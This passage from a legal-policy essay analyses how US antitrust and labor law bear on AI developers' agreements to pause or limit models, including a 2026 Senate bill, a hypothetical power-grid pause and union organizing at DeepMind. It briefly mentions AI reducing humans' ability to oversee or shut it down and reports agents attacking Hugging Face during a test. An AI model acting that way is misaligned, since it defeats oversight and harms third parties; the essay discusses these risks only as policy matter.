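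Two developers could use the act to set up a joint testing laboratory but not to agree on a general pause. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction protects the venture's confidential information. The act is also poorly suited to emergencies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that AI research moves fast and that a formal contract is often the wrong tool for researchers who need to warn a competitor.

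The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is better suited to urgent warnings. It lets companies share information about cyber threats and help one another respond to them, for a cybersecurity purpose, without violating antitrust law or having to notify the antitrust agencies. But it does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. The act covers a warning that someone is breaking into data centers, but normally not a warning that a chatbot can explain how to make a pathogen, because that danger does not involve an attack on a computer system.

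The 2015 act has also become unreliable. It lapsed in the fall of 2025, and Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026. MeriTalk reported that lawmakers left a further renewal out of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Congress later extended the act to September 30, 2026, so the exemption protects companies after that date only if Congress has renewed it again.

### Agreements under government supervision

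Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects a much wider range of conduct but gives the government control over it. If conditions may directly threaten the national defense, the president or a delegated official can invite companies to make a "voluntary agreement." The act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The procedure has four main stages:

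1. An official announces the planning meetings in advance and chairs them. The meetings are generally open to interested people, and the government keeps a full transcript.
2. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government publishes this finding.
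4. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor the agreement, which expires after five years unless officials renew it.

Companies that follow these rules have a defense to civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal law and similar state laws. They lose it if the plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in August 2020 to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic.

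Developers could propose a pause under this section if, for example, their newest models could shut down a power grid. But an official would have to sponsor the agreement, and the attorney general would have to accept that joint testing or a limited release would not be enough. The administration's description of a broad exemption as "moat-digging" suggests that no official would sponsor a general slowdown now.

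### The television networks' guidelines on violence

Of the four statutes, the Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 is the closest to an exemption for capability limits, because it let competitors agree on limits to what they sold. Senator Paul Simon wanted the television networks to reduce violence in their programs. The networks were wary of joint standards, partly because the Justice Department had sued their trade association in 1979 over its rules on advertising.

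Congress exempted joint discussions and agreements in the television industry from antitrust law for three years, but only to develop and publish voluntary guidelines on violence. The exemption did not cover anything that resulted in a boycott. ABC, CBS and NBC issued joint standards in December 1992, about a year before the exemption expired, but each network still decided what to broadcast.

The guidelines evidently did not satisfy Congress, which in 1996 required manufacturers to fit new televisions with a chip that lets parents block violent programs. An equivalent exemption for AI would let developers write a common rule against helping with biological weapons, but not punish a company that ignored it.

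### The risks covered by the 2026 bill

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect much more than guidelines. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate as S. 5105 on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9914 in the House. The bill lists six risks, each defined as the potential for AI to do one of the following:

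- Fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft or copying, or be developed or deployed by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- Disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- Substantially reduce the ability of its developer, an auditor or a government to oversee it or shut it down.
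- Improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four outcomes.
- Be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of one of the other outcomes or benefits one of the four countries.

The fifth risk matches one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down, which is that AI is helping to build its own successors. But the list leaves out lost jobs, copyright infringement and harm to users' mental health, so film studios could not use the exemption to agree among themselves to protect writers from AI.

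The list defines the risks within its subjects broadly. Several have no minimum probability, so a model needs only the "potential" to help substantially with a weapon. Almost any model that writes excellent code might meet that standard. The exemption's limits therefore depend mostly on what the companies agree to do and why.

### Sharing information under the bill

The bill's first exemption covers companies that exchange information or assistance about a listed risk in good faith. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The companies would not have to notify anyone. A company that receives information would have to use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses, such as keeping a rival's test results away from its sales staff.

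This exemption does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The sponsors took most of that wording from the 2015 cybersecurity act but left out its reference to customer lists and plans for future competition. The omission would help companies identify suspicious accounts, and would also make it easier for them to exchange release dates.

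### Agreements to delay or limit AI

The second exemption matters most for a coordinated pause. It would let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" that reduce a listed risk by delaying or limiting the release, use, development or training of AI. It would also cover limits on testing and evaluation. Limiting tests can reduce risk because the tests themselves can be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one.

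Before the delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill has no waiting period and does not require the department to approve the delay or reply to the notice, so companies could stop training the day after they send it.

The bill also sets no time limit. Companies could agree to stop for six weeks or until they all considered the risk under control, and they would not have to report on their progress or justify the pause again after a year. Nor would they have to show that a milder measure would have failed, a finding the attorney general must make under section 708.

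The ban on price fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to the exemption for sharing information. A summary from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, a sponsor, describes the ban more broadly. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists those practices under "What Stays Illegal" without mentioning the limitation. An agreement on subscription prices would still be illegal, because it neither delays nor limits AI. But if several developers agreed to deny computing capacity to a start-up that refused to join their pause, they could argue that they were limiting the development of AI to reduce a listed risk. The delay clause does not expressly exclude boycotts.

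A court might reject that argument, since the Supreme Court reads antitrust exemptions narrowly. Market division is another gap. If one developer gave up biology models and another gave up cybersecurity models, each could call its promise a safety limit. Congress could close both gaps by applying the ban to delay agreements too, while making clear that a pause on the members' own models is not a boycott.

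### Proving an exclusive purpose

Companies that delay AI together must do so for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, though the bill's definition allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. Developers almost always have some commercial interest in a pause, because it saves money on training and reduces pressure from rivals. A court would have to decide whether such a benefit is a separate purpose or only a side effect.

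The wording helps the companies somewhat because it refers to parts of the action, not to every motive of the people who chose it. A delay limited to models that failed a biological weapons test would have one evident purpose. If the agreement also delayed a video generator that had passed every test, that part would need another explanation.

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the defendants must raise it and show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose it requires. A judge could rarely decide this from the complaint alone, so plaintiffs could often demand internal emails and question executives before the defendants won. The exemption would therefore reduce the risk of paying damages more than it would reduce the cost of being sued.

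### Secrecy and injunctions

Notices of a delay would be exempt from public records requests, and government officials would have to withhold them "without discretion." Secrecy makes sense when a notice describes how to misuse a model. But the secrecy would also cover the names of the companies, the length of the pause and the products affected, so customers might not know that a delay resulted from an agreement.

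Officials could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction and, if so, to pursue it. Read literally, this limit would stop the Antitrust Division from passing a warning about a pathogen to health officials. The developers could still warn those officials themselves, but Congress could easily add an exception for emergencies.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies cannot prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the delay is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. An American pause might increase those risks if it gave a Chinese developer time to take the lead. As Lawfare notes, Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up".

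Harm to customers is not a separate ground for an injunction. If a pause reduced the risk slightly and cost subscribers billions of dollars, the companies could keep the exemption as long as they proved their purpose. If a sincere pause made the world more dangerous, the attorney general could have it stopped, but subscribers could not collect damages.

### One pause, from notice to lawsuit

Suppose Congress had passed the bill, and in March 2027 Google discovered that its unreleased model could take control of a power grid. Google then warned OpenAI and Anthropic, which found the same ability in their own unreleased models. The first exemption would cover these exchanges, so the companies would not have to notify the Justice Department, but each would have to limit what its staff could do with the others' results.

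The companies then agree not to release any model with that ability for 90 days while they build safeguards. On March 8 they send the Antitrust Division a notice that describes the danger to the grid and the 90-day limit, and the pause starts the next day. The Justice Department may ask questions or go to court, but if it stays silent, the agreement is not approved and can still be challenged later.

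In June, Google and Anthropic have working safeguards and OpenAI does not. The three companies extend the pause by 60 days so that nobody gains an advantage. They need a new notice, because the first covered only a 90-day pause. They also have a harder time showing an exclusive purpose, because although OpenAI's model is still dangerous, extending the pause on the other two mainly protects OpenAI's market position. Google and Anthropic could reply that OpenAI would not have paused without a promise to finish together. That may be true, and it is a good reason to include such terms in the first notice.

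Subscribers learn of the agreement from a former employee and sue. They estimate that 30 million customers each lost $5 a month over the first three months, or $450 million. Trebling the damages brings the claim to $1.35 billion. The companies admit the agreement and plead the exemption, submitting their test results and the engineers' messages about the grid. The subscribers find an email in which a sales manager welcomes the pause as a chance to sign up customers before a rival's launch. The email would probably not defeat the exemption if the manager had no part in the decision.

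The court could treat the extension differently. If it found that a substantial part of the extension served commercial purposes, ordinary antitrust law would apply, possibly including the per se rule. The subscribers would already have proof of an agreement, because the companies had to admit to one to claim the exemption. The subscribers would still have to prove how much the additional 60 days cost them.

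The bill would not help the defendants in *Buist* in the same way. It has no provision for past conduct, and nobody could have given the required notice before the alleged slowdown.

### The attempt to put an exemption in the defense bill

The sponsors first tried to attach the exemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, which attracts members whose own bills might never get a vote. Latta submitted a version to the House Rules Committee in June (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment in the Senate (*Congressional Record*, July 13, 2026).

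Both earlier amendments covered exchanges of information to coordinate a delay, whereas the July 23 bill expressly covers agreements to delay. Latta's amendment required companies to notify both the FTC and the attorney general, either of whom could end the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the July 23 bill, companies notify only the Justice Department, and a court decides whether the exemption applies.

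The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Democrats voted against opening debate on the Senate's version, according to a July 15 news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), and lawmakers were also trying to add measures to limit China's access to AI chips. By October 15 the Senate bill had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

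*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold 2026), published in September, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. Its headline describes only an attempt, which suggests that the deal did not hold. The exemption had not become law through the defense bill by November 17. The bill was still pending that day, when former congressman Todd Tiahrt called for a version without provisions that he thought would hurt the chip industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

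### The case for an exemption

Supporters' most convincing argument concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Schiff's office cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. An attacker can spread its requests across several developers so that no single developer sees the whole campaign. The developers could detect such a campaign more easily by comparing suspicious accounts and patterns of use.

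There is also some direct evidence that antitrust law discourages this cooperation. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it," he said, because of antitrust concerns. He speaks for an industry that wants the exemption, but his account is more specific than a complaint that the law is unclear. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

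The same article argues for joint delays. A developer can slow distillation by first releasing a powerful model only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But if a competitor sells a comparable model to everyone, a Chinese lab can copy that one instead. A limited release may therefore work only if every company with a similar model takes part, and an agreement to do so could be illegal per se.

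Joint delays could also give the government more time to test models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. If several developers thought the government needed 90 days, each might fear losing customers by waiting alone. The bill would let them agree to wait together if their aim was to reduce a listed risk.

Supporters prefer a statute to agency guidance, which does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The agencies issued a statement on cyber threats in 2014, but companies still had enough doubts that Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption 20 months later. Small companies could benefit most from a clear rule, since they have fewer lawyers and many do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

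The bill has support from groups that often disagree about technology policy. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat Chinese Espionage* (2026), a press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, includes endorsements from Google, the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety. Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, considers the exemption "well crafted" to limit the competitive risk of sharing information.

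These endorsements mostly concern threats from abroad and information sharing. The sponsors' list of key provisions in the same release omits agreements to delay or limit AI, although this part of the bill changes antitrust law most. Just Security is the defender most closely connected to the bill, because its writers work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the text.

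### The case against an exemption

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and instead proposes a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has better leadership. The article, published in the *Washington Monthly*, presents the view of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The distinction between safety talks and an exemption is useful because companies can discuss a danger without gaining the right to decide together how fast their products improve.

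The bill's text gives critics reason to worry about the delay clause in particular. The four leading developers could agree to stop training larger models, keep the notice secret and maintain the agreement for years. If customers never learned of the agreement, they would not sue, and the developers would never have to prove their purpose.

Just Security answers that the burden of proof, the notice and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction make abuse highly unlikely. The burden of proof is a serious deterrent, since companies that fail to meet it still face treble damages. The injunction is less reassuring because it depends on an official who may share the companies' goals, and the public could not check whether that official had examined the notice closely.

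Another objection is that the government should decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers have technical knowledge that officials lack, but they also have a financial stake in the decision. If they set the limit, those who might lose from it, such as a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic model, have no say. Supporters of an exemption can reply that Congress is too slow to judge each model, and that under current law the likely alternative to a joint pause is no pause. That reply justifies a short emergency exemption better than an open-ended one.

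Even a perfect exemption would not force any developer to stop. It would let willing developers trust one another's promises, but a company that expected to gain when the others stopped could carry on. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) similarly argues that voluntary safety codes are only as strong as their weakest participant and have no means of enforcement.

### How Congress could design a narrower exemption

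The existing statutes offer several ways to limit a private pause. The table compares their main safeguards with those in the 2026 bill.

| Law or bill | Government approval | Time limit | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | None | None | Companies' names and the venture's aims |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | None | Expires unless Congress renews it | None |
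| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Sponsoring official and attorney general | Five years, renewable | Official findings and generally open meetings |
| Television Program Improvement Act | None | Three years | None required |
| 2026 bill, delay agreements | None, but prior notice | None | None, because notices are secret |

**Supervision.** Brookings proposes that companies and civil society develop AI safety standards under government oversight. One of its models is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that writes rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Another is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes standards to prevent blackouts and answers to a federal energy regulator. Brookings does not want safety cooperation to restrict output, so its proposal would not authorize a pause,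 but the same kind of oversight could apply to one.

Agency supervision can affect whether a private restraint is exempt from antitrust law, as two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without giving him a hearing. The Court allowed his antitrust suit, noting that the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court found fixed brokerage commissions exempt because Congress had given the SEC direct authority over them and the agency had used it. Congress could require similar supervision for AI by letting a pause start immediately but ending it after 14 days unless an agency approved it.

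A pause and the law that permits it need separate time limits. Limiting each pause to perhaps 90 days, with renewal only on new evidence, would keep an emergency measure from becoming an ordinary way to avoid competition. An expiry date for the law would make Congress review the results. That date should not be too soon, because Congress may fail to renew even a law with broad support, as the lapse of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act shows. Existing pauses could continue briefly after the law expired, so that developers would not have to release dangerous models that same day.

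Congress could require a public and a confidential version of each notice of a safety agreement. The government would publish the companies' names, the general danger, the products affected and the end date, but keep the technical details secret. Customers could then challenge a suspicious pause without learning how to misuse the model. Some developers would object that the public version still revealed their release plans, but customers have a strong interest in knowing when competitors have agreed to delay a product.

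**Seats for workers and the public.** None of the four statutes reserves a place for labor representatives. A board that reviewed pauses could include some, along with independent scientists and customer representatives. A nurses' union might know that hospitals depended on a tool the developers planned to withdraw. Outside members would be less useful in the first hours of an emergency, when few people should see the technical details, so the board could review a pause after it began. Their presence should not by itself exempt the agreement, just as a union's participation does not protect employers who use the union to shut competitors out of a market.

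**State law.** The research act and section 708 both apply to state laws that are similar to federal antitrust law. The 2026 bill uses the cybersecurity act's definition, which includes a state law only if it is consistent with federal antitrust law. A state attorney general could argue that a state law forbidding an exempt pause is inconsistent and so remains in force. The sponsors added that laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict," but this does little to settle what happens when they do conflict. Congress could state that the exemption applies to every state antitrust law.

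Even if the exemption expressly covered state antitrust law, other claims would remain. Subscribers might allege that a developer broke its contract or misled them about upcoming features. The exemption also would not affect European competition law, so the European Commission could investigate companies over a pause that Congress had exempted.

**Damages.** A company can lose the whole exemption if a court disagrees with it about one substantial part of a pause. Congress could follow the research act and limit damages to actual losses if the companies gave full notice and had a reasonable basis for the pause. In the power grid example, subscribers' maximum recovery for the first three months would fall from $1.35 billion to $450 million. The companies would still pay for the harm they caused, but the threat of treble damages would be less likely to deter them from acting in a real emergency.

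### Laws that order a pause

Congress could order developers to stop instead of exempting a private agreement, and compliance would raise no antitrust problem. American regulators already have such powers in other industries. In March 2019, after two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Every American airline that flew the plane had to stop at once, so none lost customers to a competitor that kept flying it.

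The government has already forced one AI company to withdraw models. In 2026, the executive branch placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls for 18 days because of concerns about what they could do, according to Just Security. Anthropic did not need its rivals' consent to comply, but the order covered only its products and so put it at a disadvantage that a general rule would avoid.

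The simplest law requiring a pause would forbid, for a year, any training run above a fixed amount of computing power. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, but the rule would stop some harmless projects and miss a dangerous model trained by a more efficient method. A rule based on test results would target dangerous models more accurately, but Congress would have to decide who ran the tests and how a developer could appeal.

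Licensing can have a similar effect. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have barred companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing program. Violators would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

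Congress could also let an agency issue binding orders that draw on private expertise. Under a 1937 law, the secretary of agriculture can limit how much of certain crops reaches the market, usually after two-thirds of the growers vote in favor. The order binds the companies that handle the crop, including those that opposed it. An AI law could let developers propose a pause, give customers and smaller companies a few days to object, and let an agency impose it on everyone. Growers have used farm orders to keep prices up, so an AI agency would need its own evidence of danger, not just the developers' votes.

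A mandate protects developers from antitrust liability only for the conduct it requires. If Congress banned training runs above a certain size and the developers privately agreed to stop smaller runs too, they would need a separate exemption for the additional limit.

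## The same AI restriction signed by different parties

Until Congress passes an exemption or orders a pause itself, the legality of a safety promise depends as much on who signs it as on what it restricts. The table compares different groups of signatories to the same clause, under which no signatory will deploy model X until it passes test Y. In this example, X is any model that can break into computer networks unaided, and Y measures whether its developer can stop it from doing so without permission.

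| Who signs | Likely result | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Lawful | Section 1 requires an agreement, and a company that sets its own release conditions has not made one. |
| One developer and its staff's union | Probably lawful, even without an exemption | The labor exemption is doubtful because Y mainly protects the public. But the clause limits only one company's products, and customers can turn to its competitors. |
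| Several developers and a union, in multi-employer bargaining | Doubtful, and probably exempt only if Y also protects the staff | *Jewel Tea* and *Mackey* require a close connection to the employees' own work or conditions. Without one, a court would probably treat the clause as a pact among the developers. |
| Several developers alone | Uncertain | No labor exemption applies. The rule of reason is likely if each developer can release its model as soon as it passes, but a benefit to public safety may not count. A test that nobody could pass soon would invite the per se rule. |
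| Several developers and a union, aimed at an outside rival | No exemption, and a serious risk of liability | *Pennington* removes the exemption if the union promised to impose the clause on the rival, and *Allen Bradley* does so if the clause is part of a plan to close the market. The plaintiff must still prove an unreasonable restraint. |

A clause signed by one company can usually withstand an antitrust challenge without the labor exemption. Developers would need the exemption most if all the leading ones signed, because customers could not switch to a leading developer without the restriction. The exemption is also least certain in that case, because the developers would have to defend a clause that does little for the union's members in particular.

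A different test could change the result for multi-employer bargaining. Suppose Y required each developer to show that the model would not replace the engineers who maintain its systems. A court would probably exempt that clause, even if customers had to wait just as long for the model. Unions have already won terms of this kind from single employers. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the contract at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, requires AI to support workers and not replace them. The NewsGuild, the journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions.

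The choice of test could also be evidence of a plan against a rival. Suppose Y required an off switch for every copy of a model, which a company with downloadable models could not provide. If the developers knew this, and the union promised them that it would strike that company until it accepted the clause, the agreement would lose the exemption even if there were a sound safety reason for the test.

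### Risk to the public and risk to workers

The duty to bargain covers "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment." That phrase easily includes a danger to employees at work, but not a danger to strangers.

The Supreme Court's best guidance on this point is *Chemical Workers v. Pittsburgh Plate Glass* (1971), a dispute over retired workers' health insurance. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the benefits of people who had already retired, because they were no longer its employees. A matter that concerns outsiders is a mandatory subject of bargaining only if it "vitally affects" the employment terms of workers in the bargaining unit. A pandemic that a developer's model helped to start would harm its engineers as members of the public rather than as employees. A developer would also argue that deciding which products to release is central to its control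 over the business, so it has to bargain only over the effects on staff.

A union could improve its legal position by connecting the public danger to its members' work. Nurses' unions do this when they bargain for limits on patients per nurse, which protect patients and limit each nurse's workload. A union of AI workers could demand that no model go on sale until the company has enough trained staff to monitor it in shifts. It could also seek protection for engineers who report a dangerous test result, or the right to refuse certain assignments. These demands concern workload, discipline and the work itself, so they are probably mandatory subjects of bargaining. A demand that a model pass an outside test for biological weapons is probably not a mandatory subject, so the union could propose it but not lawfully strike for it.

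### When staff refuse the work themselves

Instead of seeking a contract, employees could refuse to work on model X until it passes test Y. If a union organized the refusal at several developers without help from any developer, it would rely on the statutory exemption for unions that act alone.

Two Supreme Court cases about Soviet cargo suggest how far that freedom extends. In January 1980 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) told its members to stop handling the cargo to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. ILA* (1982), the Court held that the Norris-LaGuardia Act's limits on injunctions applied despite the union's political motive, because the union and the employers disagreed over whether their contract required the work. But in *ILA v. Allied International* (1982), it held that the boycott was illegal secondary pressure, because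 the union had no dispute with the American importer, shipping line and cargo handler that lost business.

Engineers who refused to work on their own employer's model would be in a dispute with that employer, which helps them under the first decision. Data center staff at Google who refused to run a training job for another developer would be more like the dockworkers in the second. A plaintiff could also argue that engineers who strike to protect the public are not acting in their union's own interest, as *Hutcheson* requires. Courts that let unions pursue unwise or selfish goals might reject that argument because it would penalize a union for being unselfish. Neither cargo decision resolves this, since neither was an antitrust case.

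Employees who are protected from antitrust law can still lose their jobs. Under the NLRB's decisions, an employer can discipline employees who keep working for pay but refuse part of their duties. Employees who walk out completely over pay or conditions have more protection, but employers have been able to replace them permanently since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938). Visa holders and people with valuable unvested shares would risk more than most strikers.

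### Which employees could bargain

Federal labor law gives bargaining rights to professional employees, a category that would include most AI researchers. It excludes independent contractors, which may leave out some of the people who rate and label data for AI companies. It also excludes supervisors, who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. Supervisor status depends on a person's authority rather than their job title, so a "team lead" who only coordinates a project may be covered, but one who can dismiss people is not.

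The exclusion of managerial employees is a more serious problem for capability limits. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held that professors at a private university had no bargaining rights because they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. If researchers won the power to decide which models their company released, the company could argue that they were managers too. The Court noted, however, that the Board had treated architects and engineers who led project teams as employees. A researcher who runs safety tests and reports the results is therefore probably an employee, but a committee of researchers with a veto over releases might not be. A union could reduce the risk by giving the veto to an outside evaluator.

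Even a union with a clear right to bargain would have to win recognition separately at each company. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) contrasts this with much of Western Europe, where workers can bargain for an entire sector, and adds that American employers can delay recognition for months or years through legal challenges. Companies could release several generations of models during such a delay.

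Few workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to unions. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn 2026) cites federal figures that put the share at 3.7 percent, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. High pay and stock options are part of the reason.

### Organizing at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to bargain over an AI developer's conduct is in London, where Google DeepMind has much of its research staff. In 2025 the company dropped a commitment not to use its employees' work for weapons or surveillance tools. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the vote did not include the rest of the staff.

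The organizers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the abandoned commitment, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right of "moral refusal," which would let employees decline certain projects. These demands mostly concern who uses Google's AI and for what purpose, and would not stop DeepMind from training a more capable model.

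Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the parties could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can require an employer to recognize a union.

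The campaign attracted more attention in October, when *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the campaign, had resigned. She objected that the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. Steinhorn reports that she also published an employment agreement barring DeepMind researchers for life from disparaging the company, and that the company is now looking to amend those clauses.

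As of December 1, 2026, the staff had not voted on whether to unionize. According to Steinhorn, the union would win the right to negotiate for about 1,200 employees if a majority of those voting supported it. Management argues that even then it would have to negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies employees work on.

If the DeepMind union wins recognition through Britain's arbitration committee, management would have a good argument that it must bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, the subjects that compulsory recognition covers by default. The two sides can agree to discuss more, but the union could insist on bargaining over fewer subjects than an American union can.

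The right of moral refusal may still have the best legal prospects of the union's demands. In *BBC v. Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to block the broadcast of a soccer final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, the kind in which British law protects a union that organizes a strike. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing members from such broadcasts. A judge in Britain's highest court later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute merely by demanding a contract term, and the statutory definition is now stricter. Even so, a demand for a clause about employees' own assignments is much closer to a trade dispute than a demand that Google cancel a Pentagon contract.

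Such a clause could limit the company in practice if many researchers used it. Steinhorn's sources believe that DeepMind could not easily replace its researchers, and Liguori argues that AI companies cannot withstand strikes. The researchers' leverage may not last, since the organizers also expect companies to claim that automation can replace them. Lovely makes the same point in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

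### Efforts at other companies

Google has been more willing to let unions talk to its staff than to bargain with them over its products. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the union Prospect announced an agreement in November 2026 that lets it speak to Google employees across the UK. This access gives Prospect a chance to recruit but no right to negotiate.

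In the United States, AI workers have mostly used petitions and open letters. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's refusal to allow its AI to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Worker groups from Amazon, Google and Microsoft issued their first joint statement on the same dispute, reproduced in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026). In the largest recent petition at Google, 4,500 employees asked in July for more protection against layoffs, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026).

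A union of AI workers might not want slower development. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists, proposes a union that would demand a pause from several developers at once. Some commenters doubt that researchers are more cautious than their managers, because researchers may enjoy building new systems and own shares that gain value if their company succeeds. Cautious people may also move to the developer they consider safest, which would leave fewer union supporters at the others. The original poster replies that having to negotiate with a union would probably make a company move more carefully, even if the union's members are no more cautious than their managers. That is plausible if the union has asked for safety terms, but a union that cares mainly about pay could give those terms up for a raise.

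### A union as cover for employers

Developers might seek the labor exemption for their own pact by finding a union to propose it, but the exemption requires genuine bargaining. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act also forbids an employer to dominate a union or support it financially. If four developers founded an "association of safety researchers," paid its expenses and wrote its demands, the association would be illegal and would give them no antitrust defense.

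A harder case is a real union whose members also benefit from less competition. Suppose engineers hold shares worth far more than their salaries, and they ask every developer to delay new models because slower competition would raise profits. They would sincerely want the clause and might bargain hard for it, but the union in *Allen Bradley* was also sincere and still lost the exemption. A court would have to ask whether the engineers were protecting their working conditions or their investments.

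The union's record would probably matter most. A union that had demanded safety tests for years, over management's objections, and accepted a smaller raise to get them would have good evidence of real bargaining.

### Whether the reasons for protecting unions apply to developers

Congress let workers combine to offset their employers' greater bargaining power. Developers who want an antitrust exemption can argue that they also face pressure, since competition, according to Lawfare, rewards cutting corners on safety.

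The best argument for extending the labor rationale is that Congress never made unions prove that their contracts help consumers. It accepted some loss of competition to benefit people other than customers. The potential victims of an AI disaster are not necessarily customers either, and they have less bargaining power than workers, who can quit or strike. It seems strange that dockworkers may keep remotely operated cranes out of a port to save their jobs, but developers may not agree to keep a model off the market to prevent a pandemic.

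Congress has also extended this kind of protection beyond employees. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers, who are independent producers, process and market their crops together through cooperatives. Developers could argue that the law has never reserved collective action for wage earners.

But the farmers combined to deal with larger buyers, just as workers combine to deal with larger employers. In both cases Congress strengthened the weaker side of a bargain for that side's benefit. The leading AI developers are already the stronger side in their dealings with subscribers. An exemption would strengthen them further without giving any power to the people they say they want to protect.

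People who fear an AI disaster also cannot vote out Anthropic or OpenAI, or sue either company for negotiating a weak safety test. Workers, by contrast, can vote a union in or out, and the union has a legal duty to represent everyone in the bargaining unit fairly.

The analogy between a union's AI clause and an agreement among AI developers fails most clearly in how the terms are bargained. If a union asks a studio for an AI clause that would cost $10 million, the studio will resist or demand something in return, so the union has to decide what the clause is worth. If four developers agree to each cancel a $1 billion training run, each saves that amount, so none has the same reason to resist. The subscribers who would have received a better model take no part in the negotiation.

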